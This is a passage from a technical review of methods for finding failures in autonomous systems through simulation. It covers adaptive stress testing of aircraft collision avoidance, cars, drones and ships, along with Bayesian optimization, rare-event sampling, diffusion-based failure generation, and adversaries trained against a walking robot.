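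The individual cases were more informative. In one, a climbing plane and a descending plane were approaching each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but they could not do so before the planes crossed in altitude. It then gave stronger advice in the same direction, which brought the planes back together. With TCAS, which gave no advice in this encounter, the planes passed safely. ACAS X generally alerts later than TCAS, which helped it cut alerts by about half in one large set of simulated encounters. The search found situations in which alerting late makes a collision more likely, so the designers could weigh that risk against the benefit of fewer unnecessary alerts.

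TCAS failed in a different way when two planes approached each other almost head-on at the same altitude. It gave its first advice just as they crossed in altitude, so following the advice brought them closer. TCAS then reversed its advice, but the planes crossed again before the pilots reacted. The third crossing ended in a near mid-air collision. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change it.

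### What the developers already knew

The clearest design fault AST found involved three aircraft. The coordination messages work in pairs, with one plane told to climb and the other to descend. If a plane receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while they go around it. In the encounters AST found, all three planes received conflicting messages. Their pilots were then told to fly at the same vertical rate, so the planes converged without gaining vertical separation.

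When Lee and colleagues discussed this with the ACAS X team, they learned that it was a known problem with using pairwise messages for several aircraft, and that the developers of both systems were already working on it. The result is good evidence that AST can find a real design fault without hints from people who know about it, but the developers learned nothing new about how the fault arises. AST also needed a simulation with three aircraft, because searching two-aircraft encounters could not have exposed the fault.

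In some encounters, the search found another known failure, in which a pilot accelerated hard in the opposite direction to the advice during the response delay. The ACAS X team already knew about these cases, so Lee and colleagues added a penalty for them to the differential search to help it find more interesting ones. This is a practical way to look for new failures, but someone must first recognize the known failure and describe it in a formula. A penalty that is too broad could also hide a new failure that involves the same maneuver.

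Other failures that AST found depended on the simulator leaving out the effect of traffic warnings. In some two-aircraft encounters, the planes were flying level at different altitudes, and one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed. ACAS X normally warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to maneuver, and a pilot who has had such a warning is less likely to make such a move. Lee and colleagues therefore judged these encounters to be even rarer than their model predicted. AST had found the most likely failures under a disturbance model that was wrong about how pilots behave in these situations.

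The published descriptions of the remaining encounters explain how the planes came together, but not whether the developers had expected it. The results were still useful for assessing the remaining risk. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel write in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* that AST and its differential version contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Mengshoel worked on both studies.

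### From tree search to neural networks

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. Besides tree search, the researchers tried deep reinforcement learning, in which training gradually adjusts a neural network that proposes the disturbances. Unlike tree search with seeds, this method can make a useful disturbance slightly larger or smaller.

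The neural network found more likely collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues also reported that it needed less than 1 percent as many simulator steps in two scenarios and about 43 percent as many in the third, but they had multiplied the tree search figures by 100 because, in their view, it takes about 100 runs to be confident in the result. A single run of tree search needed an average of about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, compared with 800,000 for the neural network, and about 16 million in the scenario with two pedestrians, compared with one million. In the remaining scenario, where a pedestrian who kept walking would be hit, a single run of tree search needed only about 18,500 steps, while the neural network needed 800,000.

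The driving program was a simple set of rules that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues knew that this was unsafe and wanted to see whether AST could exploit it. In one scenario it did, which suggested that the car should also watch people approaching from the sidewalk. In the other two, the pedestrian walked towards the car and was to blame for the collision, so the results didn't show how to improve the car. The search returned these collisions because any collision counted as a failure. Koren and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of responsibility in traffic.

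This first neural network needed the simulator's internal state as input and had to be retrained for every starting situation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, addressed both problems with a network that retains information about its earlier disturbances. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applied the method to learned controllers that act on camera images, where the agent's disturbances are changes to the images.

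All these versions work best with a miss distance. Without one, the agent gets no sign that it is approaching a failure, and the reward for likely disturbances can lead it away from one, because a mature system rarely fails under ordinary conditions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must complete long sequences of actions before scoring. Go-Explore keeps a pool of moments reached in earlier runs, picks one, replays the disturbances that led there, and explores from that point. It found collisions at the crosswalk without using the distance between car and pedestrian, in scenarios where tree search and the earlier neural network found none. The method could help with specifications that return only "pass" or "fail".

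### Carrying failures to a costlier simulator

An accurate driving simulator may generate sensor data and run the car's complete software, which makes every step slow, and AST can require thousands of runs. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search in a faster, less accurate simulator, then use the backward algorithm to look for similar failures in the accurate one.

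The backward algorithm takes a failure from the fast simulator and starts the agent ten steps before its end, in the slow simulator. Once the agent finds a failure from there, the starting point moves back four steps and the agent trains again, until it can produce a failure from the beginning of the run. The agent also tries random variations along the way, so the final failure can differ from the original. If the starting point has moved back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm rejects the original as spurious, meaning that it probably resulted from errors in the fast simulator.

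Koren and colleagues tested this in the crosswalk scenario with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table gives the number of steps each search took to find a failure. In the fourth column, the agent started from the neural network it had trained in the low-fidelity simulator.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Costly simulator, direct search | Costly simulator, backward algorithm | The same, with earlier network | Cheap simulator, first search |
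|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Simple noise instead of a laser-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The method saves the most time when steps in the faster simulator take almost no time. In the third test, the two searches together took more steps than a direct search, although most were in the faster simulator. Reusing the earlier network was faster in these tests, but in other cases it found no failure where starting with a new network did. Koren and colleagues also found a failure in DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by Nvidia, in 4,060 steps and ten hours. The car still used the simple rule-based driver, so the test showed that the method can run on such a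 simulator but did not show that it can find faults in a mature driving system.

The backward algorithm can discard a failure that exists only in the low-fidelity simulator, but it is less suited to finding failures that exist only in the high-fidelity one. Koren and colleagues warn that starting from low-fidelity failures could make these high-fidelity failures harder to find. They accept this because they want one likely and instructive failure, and they advise against using this biased search to estimate the total probability of failure.

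### Drones, ferries and ships

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, by Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, applies AST to ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones that was then under development. The researchers searched for encounters in which two drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, and they report that deep reinforcement learning performed significantly better than the earlier tree search. Random testing usually has to be aimed at suspected weaknesses to produce such rare events. The researchers argue that this conflicts with the purpose of independent testing, which is to discover "unforeseen issues", and that AST depends less on the tester's suspicions. The tester still chooses the disturbances and defines what counts as a failure.

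Vatle and colleagues faced the second of these choices when they tested an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a driverless passenger ferry that operated in Trondheim for three weeks in 2022. The agent steered other vessels and added errors to the ferry's estimates of their positions. At first, most of the failures it found were vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still. The navigation system was hardly to blame for these collisions, so Vatle and colleagues changed the definition of failure to include only collisions in which the ferry was moving. The agent found failures almost as often when it treated the simulator as a black box. They reported failures in about 8.1 percent of simulations when the agent chose seeds without seeing the simulator's state, and in about 9 percent when it had full access.

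In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues trained an agent to steer two ships towards a third with a collision avoidance system. To make the ships move plausibly, the agent set waypoints instead of controlling the rudders directly, and its reward favored smooth courses. The reward also favored headings that would intercept the third ship. The best-performing type of agent needed more than five days of training on 64 processor cores. In the main experiment, it caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations on which it had trained.

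The avoidance system could respond to only one ship at a time. Sitorus and colleagues already knew this and gave the agent two ships to exploit it, so the collisions show that the search works but reveal little that was unforeseen. A second experiment is more useful to anyone who tests successive versions of a controller. When they changed the avoidance maneuver from a right turn to a left turn, the same agent caused only 19 collisions. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations with each. Most of the earlier drop therefore occurred because the agent had learned to defeat the old version, not because the new one was safer.

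## Bayesian optimization, rare-event sampling and generative search

Adaptive stress testing can take hundreds of thousands of simulator steps, and it searches only for the most likely failure. Bayesian optimization can work with a few hundred runs if there are only a few disturbances to set. Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails, and generative models produce large numbers of varied failures.

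### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization suits simulators in which each run takes a lot of computing time. An engineer supplies a short list of parameters with their ranges, such as the strength of a push and the friction of the floor, and a specification that gives each run a robustness value. After a few random tests, the algorithm repeatedly fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of every untested setting, uses an acquisition rule to pick the next setting, runs the simulator there and adds the result to its data.

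The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value $m_n$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ for each setting $\mathbf{e}$. After $n$ tests with robustness values $\mathbf{y}_n$, these are

$$m_n(\mathbf{e}) = \mathbf{k}_n(\mathbf{e})\,(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(\mathbf{e}) = k(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}) - \mathbf{k}_n(\mathbf{e})\,(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_n(\mathbf{e})^{\top}.$$

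The kernel function $k$ specifies how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. The vector $\mathbf{k}_n(\mathbf{e})$ holds the kernel's values between $\mathbf{e}$ and each tested setting, the matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds its values between the tested settings, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the results.

Suppose the only disturbance is a push of 0 to 100 newtons, and a single test at 40 newtons gave a robustness value of 0.4. A common kernel is $k = e^{-(e-e')^2/2\ell^2}$. With $\ell = 20$ newtons and no noise, the model predicts the following.

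| Push (newtons) | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −1.93 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.47 | −0.59 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

One acquisition rule picks the setting with the lowest number in the last column, here 100 newtons. It picks 100 newtons over 0 only because 100 is farther from the test at 40, not because the model assumes that stronger pushes are more dangerous. If the robot falls in that run, the negative result lowers the predictions for similar pushes, and later tests tend to concentrate there. Shahrooei and colleagues use a different rule, entropy search, which picks the test that should most reduce uncertainty about which setting has the lowest robustness value.

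Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many tests, as Corso and colleagues point out. With many parameters, almost every untested setting is far from all the tested ones, so the model predicts a value of roughly zero with large uncertainty, as it does for 100 newtons in the table. Simulating a separate gust of wind at each of 200 time steps takes 200 parameters. Engineers can replace the gusts with one constant wind speed, but the search then can't find a failure that needs a particular sequence of gusts. Other algorithms keep all the parameters but narrow the search, either by fitting separate models to small promising regions or by searching a random low-dimensional slice of the full space.

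The kernel also assumes that similar settings give similar results. A walking robot's score can jump when its foot just misses the edge of a step, and a smooth model fitted to safe tests on either side will predict safety in between. The method can therefore miss a narrow region of failures, the kind an engineer is least likely to guess. Specifications with several parts also add kinks, because the score switches from one part to another. Shahrooei and colleagues describe how Ghosh and colleagues address this by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each part.

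### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization uses several simulators of the same system, from a fast, crude one to a slow, accurate one. Shahrooei and colleagues link the robustness values of neighboring simulators by the equation

$$\rho^{i}(\mathbf{e}) = \eta_i\,\rho^{i-1}(\mathbf{e}) + \rho^{i}_{\text{gap}}(\mathbf{e}),$$

where $\rho^{i-1}$ comes from the cheaper simulator and $\rho^{i}$ from the costlier one. The constant $\eta_i$ captures the overall trend, and the gap term, a Gaussian process of its own, captures where the two disagree. A cheap run with a low score thus lowers the prediction for the costly simulator as well, unless earlier costly runs have shown that the two disagree at such settings.

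In each cycle, the algorithm chooses the setting and simulator that maximize $\alpha_i(\mathbf{e})/\lambda_i$, the expected information from the run divided by a measure of the computation the simulator needs. If a run in the slower simulator needs 20 times as much computation, the algorithm chooses it only if it is expected to yield more than 20 times the information. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) assumes a computation ratio of five to one. The later version multiplies the measured ratio of running times by the similarity of the two simulators' trajectories, which reduces the faster simulator's advantage when its trajectories are misleading.

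They tested policies trained by reinforcement learning on five standard tasks, with four to nine disturbance parameters each. The table shows how much less compute each counterexample took than with ordinary Bayesian optimization on the most compute-intensive simulator. The counts include only counterexamples that this simulator confirmed.

| Task | Parameters | Cost ratio, costliest to cheapest | Saving with two simulators | Saving with three |
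|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 6 | 20.8 | 32% | 50% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 69% |
| Highway driving | 9 | 14.5 | 26% | 18% |
| Driving through a roundabout | 5 | 27.2 | 70% | 61% |

The landing task had a low compute ratio between its simulators but large savings because the simulators agreed closely. For the fifth task, merging onto a highway, Shahrooei and colleagues report savings of 58 percent with three simulators and 2.7 percent with two. They may have swapped these figures, because the version with three simulators ran half of its tests on the most compute-intensive one, compared with 8 percent for the version with two.

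Mixing simulators also made the results more reliable. Compared with a search that used only the faster simulators, the share of counterexamples that the slowest simulator confirmed was about 26 percent higher for the pole, 30 percent for the spacecraft and 12 percent for highway driving. But in every task except landing, the mixed search found fewer real counterexamples in total than ordinary Bayesian optimization on the slowest simulator, because both had the same number of runs and the mixed search used many of its runs on faster simulators. The method therefore saves computing time, but a team with enough computing time to use the slowest simulator for every run will usually find more failures with ordinary Bayesian optimization.

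In these tests, the low- and high-fidelity simulators often differed in little more than their settings. The low-fidelity highway simulator had 23 cars instead of 25, a lower simulation frequency and noisier sensors. The low-fidelity pole simulator stopped after 150 steps instead of 450, so it could not show a pole that fell later. Nobody compared any of the simulators with a physical system. If a failure occurs only in the high-fidelity simulator, it appears only in the gap term, and the algorithm can get data on it only from high-fidelity runs, which it is designed to limit.

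### Growing a search tree

Path-planning methods search by building a tree of simulator states. The best known, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks a random target state, such as a certain posture and speed of the robot. It finds the nearest state in the tree, looks for a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the target, simulates one step and adds the new state as a branch. This spreads the search across many kinds of behavior, even those with good scores, and reuses the early part of each run. The search must be able to read and restore the simulator's state, or at least replay a run exactly. It also needs a measure of distance between states, which is hard to define well. A robot leaning forward and one toppling forward can have almost the same posture, but a small push may save only the first. Corso and colleagues note that plain geometric distance ignores whether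 the system can get from one state to the other, and that long runs can require prohibitively large trees.

### Estimating how often a system fails

A developer who has to decide whether a robot is safe enough to sell needs a failure rate as well as examples. Random testing gives one but wastes nearly all its runs if failures are rare. Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, that makes failures common, and then corrects for the exaggeration:

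$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failed runs}} w(\mathbf{x}), \qquad w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, failed or not. Each failed run has weight $w = p/q$, which is small if the proposal made that run much more likely than it is in operation.

The robot falls after a moderate push on a wet floor (one run in 100,000), a sensor dropout on a slope (one in a million) or a violent shove (one in a billion). If the proposal produces the push on the wet floor in one run out of ten, the robot falls this way about 100 times in 1,000 runs, and each fall has a weight of $0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001$. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, the correct rate for this failure. With random testing, 1,000 runs would have a 1 percent chance of producing even one such fall.

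The estimate is unreliable when the proposal never or rarely produces one of the failures. Suppose it often produces the sensor dropout but never the push on the wet floor. The estimate is then about one in a million, an eleventh of the true rate, and repeating the procedure gives nearly the same answer each time. If the proposal instead produces the push once in a million runs, only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 runs contains it. The push has a weight of 10, so that batch gives an estimate of about 0.01, nearly a thousand times the true rate. Corso and colleagues recommend treating large weights as a sign of a poor proposal. This check can't detect a failure that never appears, because that failure has no weight, so the estimated rate covers only the failure modes that the proposal reaches.

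In theory, the best proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability in operation. Constructing it would require already knowing all the failures and the rate to be estimated. The cross-entropy method approximates this proposal iteratively. It starts with a simple distribution close to the disturbance model, often a bell curve, and draws a batch of disturbances from it. It then keeps the runs with the lowest robustness values, typically the worst 1 to 20 percent, and refits the distribution to their disturbances using the weights $p/q$. The next batch lies closer to failure, and the method repeats these steps until enough runs fail.

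The refitting is quick, but one bell curve fits two separate groups of failures poorly. If a robot falls when pushed hard from either the left or the right, the curve has to cover only one side or stretch across the harmless gentle pushes in between. Multilevel splitting doesn't use a bell curve. It divides the path to failure into levels, so that a one-in-a-million failure might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. At each level, the algorithm copies the runs that reached it, changes the copies slightly and continues. Corso and colleagues report that this handles many parameters better than the cross-entropy method.

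Early versions of a learned controller fail far more often than the final version, frequently in related ways, so their failures are useful for testing the final version. Corso and colleagues describe work by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, who used such failures to predict which situations endanger the final policy. This saves many runs, but it may miss a weakness that appeared only late in training.

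### Generating failures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, such as images, by removing the noise in small steps. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained one to produce sequences of disturbances. The network also takes a robustness value as input, much as an image generator takes a caption, so a user can request sequences that should lead to failure.

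At the outset there are hardly any failures to learn from. The training therefore begins with ordinary disturbances and their robustness values, and then repeats a loop:

1. The program picks target robustness values between the current threshold and failure, and the network generates a sequence for each.
2. The simulator runs the sequences and measures their actual robustness values.
3. The program lowers the threshold so that a set share of the new runs, 30 or 50 percent in these experiments, falls below it.
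4. The network trains on all runs collected so far that lie below the threshold.

The loop ends when the threshold reaches the failure level. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it keeps old runs, and the network can represent several separate groups of failures. In a simple test problem, training without the robustness input took twice as many rounds.

Delecki and colleagues compared the method with the cross-entropy method, which used two bell curves, and with adaptive stress testing. They collected 1,000 reference failures of each system by random testing. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. All three methods trained on the same number of simulations, either 50,000 or 100,000 depending on the system. In the table, density measures how closely the generated failures resemble the reference failures, and coverage is the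 share of reference failures with a generated failure close by.

| System and method | Density | Coverage | Share of generated runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, diffusion | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| Lunar lander, cross-entropy | none | none | 0% |
| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| F-16 autopilot, diffusion | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| F-16 autopilot, cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |
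| F-16 autopilot, adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |

Adaptive stress testing is designed to find one likely failure rather than a representative collection, so this comparison makes it look worse than it is. On the lander it produced failures most reliably, but they were nearly all alike. The diffusion model handled 1,200 disturbance values per run for the F-16, a fighter jet with an autopilot designed to pull up before the plane hits the ground. Training the model took 7.6 hours, compared with 0.7 for the cross-entropy method and 12.9 for adaptive stress testing.

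The experiment provides less evidence about finding unanticipated failures. Delecki and colleagues found separate groups of disturbances only for the lander and for an inverted pendulum. The pendulum can fall to the left or right, and the lander drifts off the pad when its measured position and angle are off by a roughly constant amount. Most engineers would have listed these failures beforehand. The systems also followed hand-designed rules, not learned controllers. Coverage was measured only against 1,000 random failures. A failure mode that accounts for one failure in 100,000 would probably be missing from that set, in which case failing to find it would not lower the score.

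*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting positions and speeds. A simulated car enters a crossroads from the south while another car arrives from one of four directions, and the disturbances are errors in the first car's measurements of the second. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each direction, generating 256 sequences per round for 5 to 30 rounds. This took 16 to 90 hours.

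| Other car's direction | Random runs per collision | Collisions, diffusion | Collisions, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 688,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 46,200 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 10,800 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 1,320 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The network's gain over random testing varied with the direction the other car came from. When it came from the south, the network's runs ended in a collision about 147,000 times as often as random ones, but when it came from the north, only about six times as often. When it came from the west, more than half of the reference collisions had no generated collision close to them. In the northern case, the cross-entropy method produced more collisions but covered far fewer kinds. Wang and colleagues explain that a method can raise its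 failure rate by concentrating on the easiest failures, which reduces variety.

### Why variety matters for surprise

A search for the most likely failure often returns one that the developers already know, because likely failures tend to turn up in ordinary testing. Running it again usually gives the same failure until someone repairs the controller or adds a penalty, as Lee and colleagues did for the aircraft whose pilots accelerated against the advice. Similarly, a search for the worst violation may keep returning the hardest possible push, which teaches the developers nothing.

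A method that samples failures in proportion to their probability can find less common ones. If an unfamiliar failure mode accounts for 1 percent of all failures, 300 independent samples will include it with a probability of about 95 percent. Someone still has to notice it among the 300 samples, so large collections of failures are useful only if a program can group them.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested such a grouping on two driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. A program turned each collision into a short list of events, such as "the other car cuts in, then brakes". It counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another, and grouped collisions whose lists were similar. This reduced about 200 collisions per policy to about 12 patterns, which the researchers checked on video. Some were predictable, such as a policy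 failing to brake when the car ahead slows down. Others were less obvious, such as one in which the policy copied the other car's lane change so closely that it hit the car from the side.

The collisions came from a two-step search. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning first drove the other car, and a genetic algorithm then replayed its successful moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. The second step increased the number of distinct collisions by 60 to 70 percent within the same budget of 4,000 runs. When Humeniuk and colleagues replayed the moves from random starting conditions instead of using the genetic algorithm, they found fewer collisions but not significantly fewer collision patterns.

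### Excluding impossible and unfair scenarios

An adversary that drives another car can always cause a collision by swerving into the car under test. Limits on each disturbance exclude impossible inputs, such as acceleration beyond what a car can physically achieve, and a disturbance model penalizes implausible ones. Neither determines whether the controller could have prevented the failure. Koren and colleagues had this problem with pedestrians who walked into the car, and called for a formal definition of responsibility.

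Humeniuk and colleagues provide such a definition for two cars on a highway, based on ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated vehicles. It requires the adversary to leave a safe distance when it starts a maneuver. For cars in the same lane that brake equally hard, the distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $b$ is their maximum braking (5 meters per second squared), $\tau$ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and $d_{\min}$ is a margin of 5 meters. If the car under test travels at 25 meters per second and the adversary cuts in ahead of it at 20, the safe distance is $22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5$ meters. A collision after a cut-in at 40 meters counts against the controller, but one after a cut-in at 20 meters does not.

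After each collision, a program checks three rules written in signal temporal logic. It discards the run if the adversary cut in too close, braked while too close in the same lane, or accelerated in the same lane behind the car under test. The rules also determine the adversary's reward, which is 30 for a valid collision. An invalid collision brings a penalty that grows with the shortfall in distance. For comparison, Humeniuk and colleagues used an older adversary that was rewarded for every collision. It found fewer valid collisions than a genetic algorithm that planned the other car's moves in advance.

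Such filters also remove failures that a developer may want to see. Human drivers do cut in at 20 meters, and these rules discard crashes that the car could have avoided by steering onto an empty shoulder. The formula assumes a certain road grip and reaction time, so on ice it would discard the wrong runs. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned the rules on 50 scenarios they had labeled by hand, and tested them only in a flat, two-dimensional simulator with one other car. Keeping the discarded collisions in a separate list would let an engineer check whether the rules removed anything important.

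### Comparing falsification tools

Since 2017, developers of falsification tools have compared them in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for software that tests and verifies control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools took part. The benchmarks include a car's automatic transmission, a chain of five cars, a pacemaker, the F-16 autopilot, and neural networks that control a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. Participants run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused violations, and an organizer checks that each input does cause one.

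This confirms the counterexamples, but it is still hard to name an overall winner because the tools do not compete on equal terms. CRLFal, a new entrant that uses reinforcement learning, was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, while ATheNA and ARIsTEO could use up to 1,500. CRLFal also entered only the version of the contest with a fixed input format. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) states that FalCAuN could not handle specifications with very short time limits, such as 0.05 seconds, and had no results for the fixed format. FReaK did not enter in 2026. In earlier tests, it had quickly found violations of two gear specifications on which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' language model failed, though that model did well on most of the others. The best choice therefore seems to depend on the problem.

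The entries also differ in how much their users already knew. ATheNA combines the robustness value with a second score that an engineer writes by hand, and its developers wrote these scores after reverse-engineering each benchmark. For two gear specifications, they gave the robustness value no weight. In one of these, the handwritten score steered the search toward first three throttle settings close to 35, 0 and 50 percent. This is a sensible way to confirm a suspected fault quickly, but it relies on the engineer to supply most of the answer. A tool's success in the competition is therefore weak evidence that it would find a failure nobody suspected.

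## Training an adversary against a walking robot

A walking robot's controller acts about fifty times a second, and a fall can depend on the timing of several small disturbances within its stride. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for such falls by training a second neural network, the adversary, to topple the four-legged robot ANYmal. They then tried the adversary's attacks on the physical robot and used the adversary to retrain the robot's controller.

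### Earlier searches for falls

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing needed about 77 hours to find one fall. The checker returned only "fell" or "stood", with no measure of how close the robot came to falling that could guide a search.

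They solved this with data from training, when the policy was weaker and fell more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability $f(x)$ of a fall from the starting posture $x$. To test the final policy, their program drew a batch of ordinary starting postures, simulated only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the robot fell. For the median of five policies, this took 33 episodes, or about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

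The program also used the predictor to estimate the failure rate. It drew starting postures in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is their distribution in normal operation and $f(x)$ is the predicted risk of failure, and corrected for the biased sampling with importance weights. If one posture had 100 times the predicted risk of another, its sampling rate relative to normal operation was therefore ten times as high. With 15,000 episodes, the estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes for the same reliability.

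Researchers have since trained similar predictors for humanoids, mostly to warn of failures during operation. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a predictor trained on one policy's walking also predicted the failure rate of a different policy, which copies human movements. The predictor in *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), built for acrobatics, correctly classified eight successful and five failed executions, and it warned of the failures about half a second ahead on average.

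*OneSteer* (2026) returns to the original purpose of finding failures before deployment. Its controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid plans each short movement from a reference motion and a random input. If the plans for one motion vary widely with the random input, the controller probably can't perform that motion. Ranking the motions by this variation requires no simulated runs. The controller failed on 91 percent of the motions in the top 2 percent of the ranking, compared with 6.8 percent of all 7,884 reference motions.

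Methods that choose a starting posture or a motion don't disturb the robot during a run. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, searched for joint-torque errors that would lower the reward of two standard simulated robots. Errors of up to 30 percent sharply reduced the four-legged robot's reward, but the two-legged robot kept its reward even with errors of up to 50 percent. Each error stayed constant throughout a run, so the search could not find failures that depend on when an error occurs.

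### What the adversary sees and controls

Shi and colleagues tested two learned controllers. The simpler one is a small network that receives the commanded speed and the robot's movements but no information about the terrain. The stronger one, by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, also receives scans of the ground and has a memory. The winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in tunnels and caves, used it to control robots, and it rarely fails in the field.

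The adversary receives the same observations as the controller it attacks, including body velocity, joint positions and, for the stronger policy, 208 measurements of ground height. It can therefore time a disturbance to the robot's stride. It doesn't need access to the controller's weights or training. Fifty times a second, it sets new values for the disturbances. Against the stronger policy, these were the limits:

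| Disturbance | What it represents | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | Hazardous commands from a user | 0.5 m/s in each direction, 0.5 rad/s turning |
| Error in estimated orientation | Noisy motion sensors and modeling errors | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Force on the feet | Stumbling and slipping | 15 newtons |

Each value can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per time step, so an orientation error takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees. Shi and colleagues based these limits on field experience. When they compared the robot's estimated orientation with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They left out joint sensor errors because these are negligible in modern sensors.

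Unlike adaptive stress testing, the method has no model of how likely each disturbance is, so the adversary treats all sequences within the limits alike, except that it favors smooth ones.

### Rewarding the adversary for a fall

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning. With the weights that Shi and colleagues list for making the robot fall, its reward at each time step is

$$r_t = -1 + 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right).$$

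The adversary loses one point for every step in which the robot has not failed, so it scores higher by causing a failure sooner. The other terms, like a robustness value, guide the adversary before it has caused any failures. The value $g_z$ is −1 when the body is upright and increases as the body tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last term grows when the torque $\tau_j$ in a joint exceeds its limit.

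An adversary trained on this reward alone tends to jump between extremes, for example from an error of +3 degrees towards −3 and back. Real orientation errors drift more smoothly. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the training objective,

$$\lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta^i \rVert_\infty,$$

where $\theta^i$ contains the weights of the network's layer $i$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm $\lVert \theta^i \rVert_\infty$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the adversary's output can change at most nine times as much as its input. Keeping the product small makes the disturbances vary gradually as the robot moves.

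### Standard push tests and human volunteers

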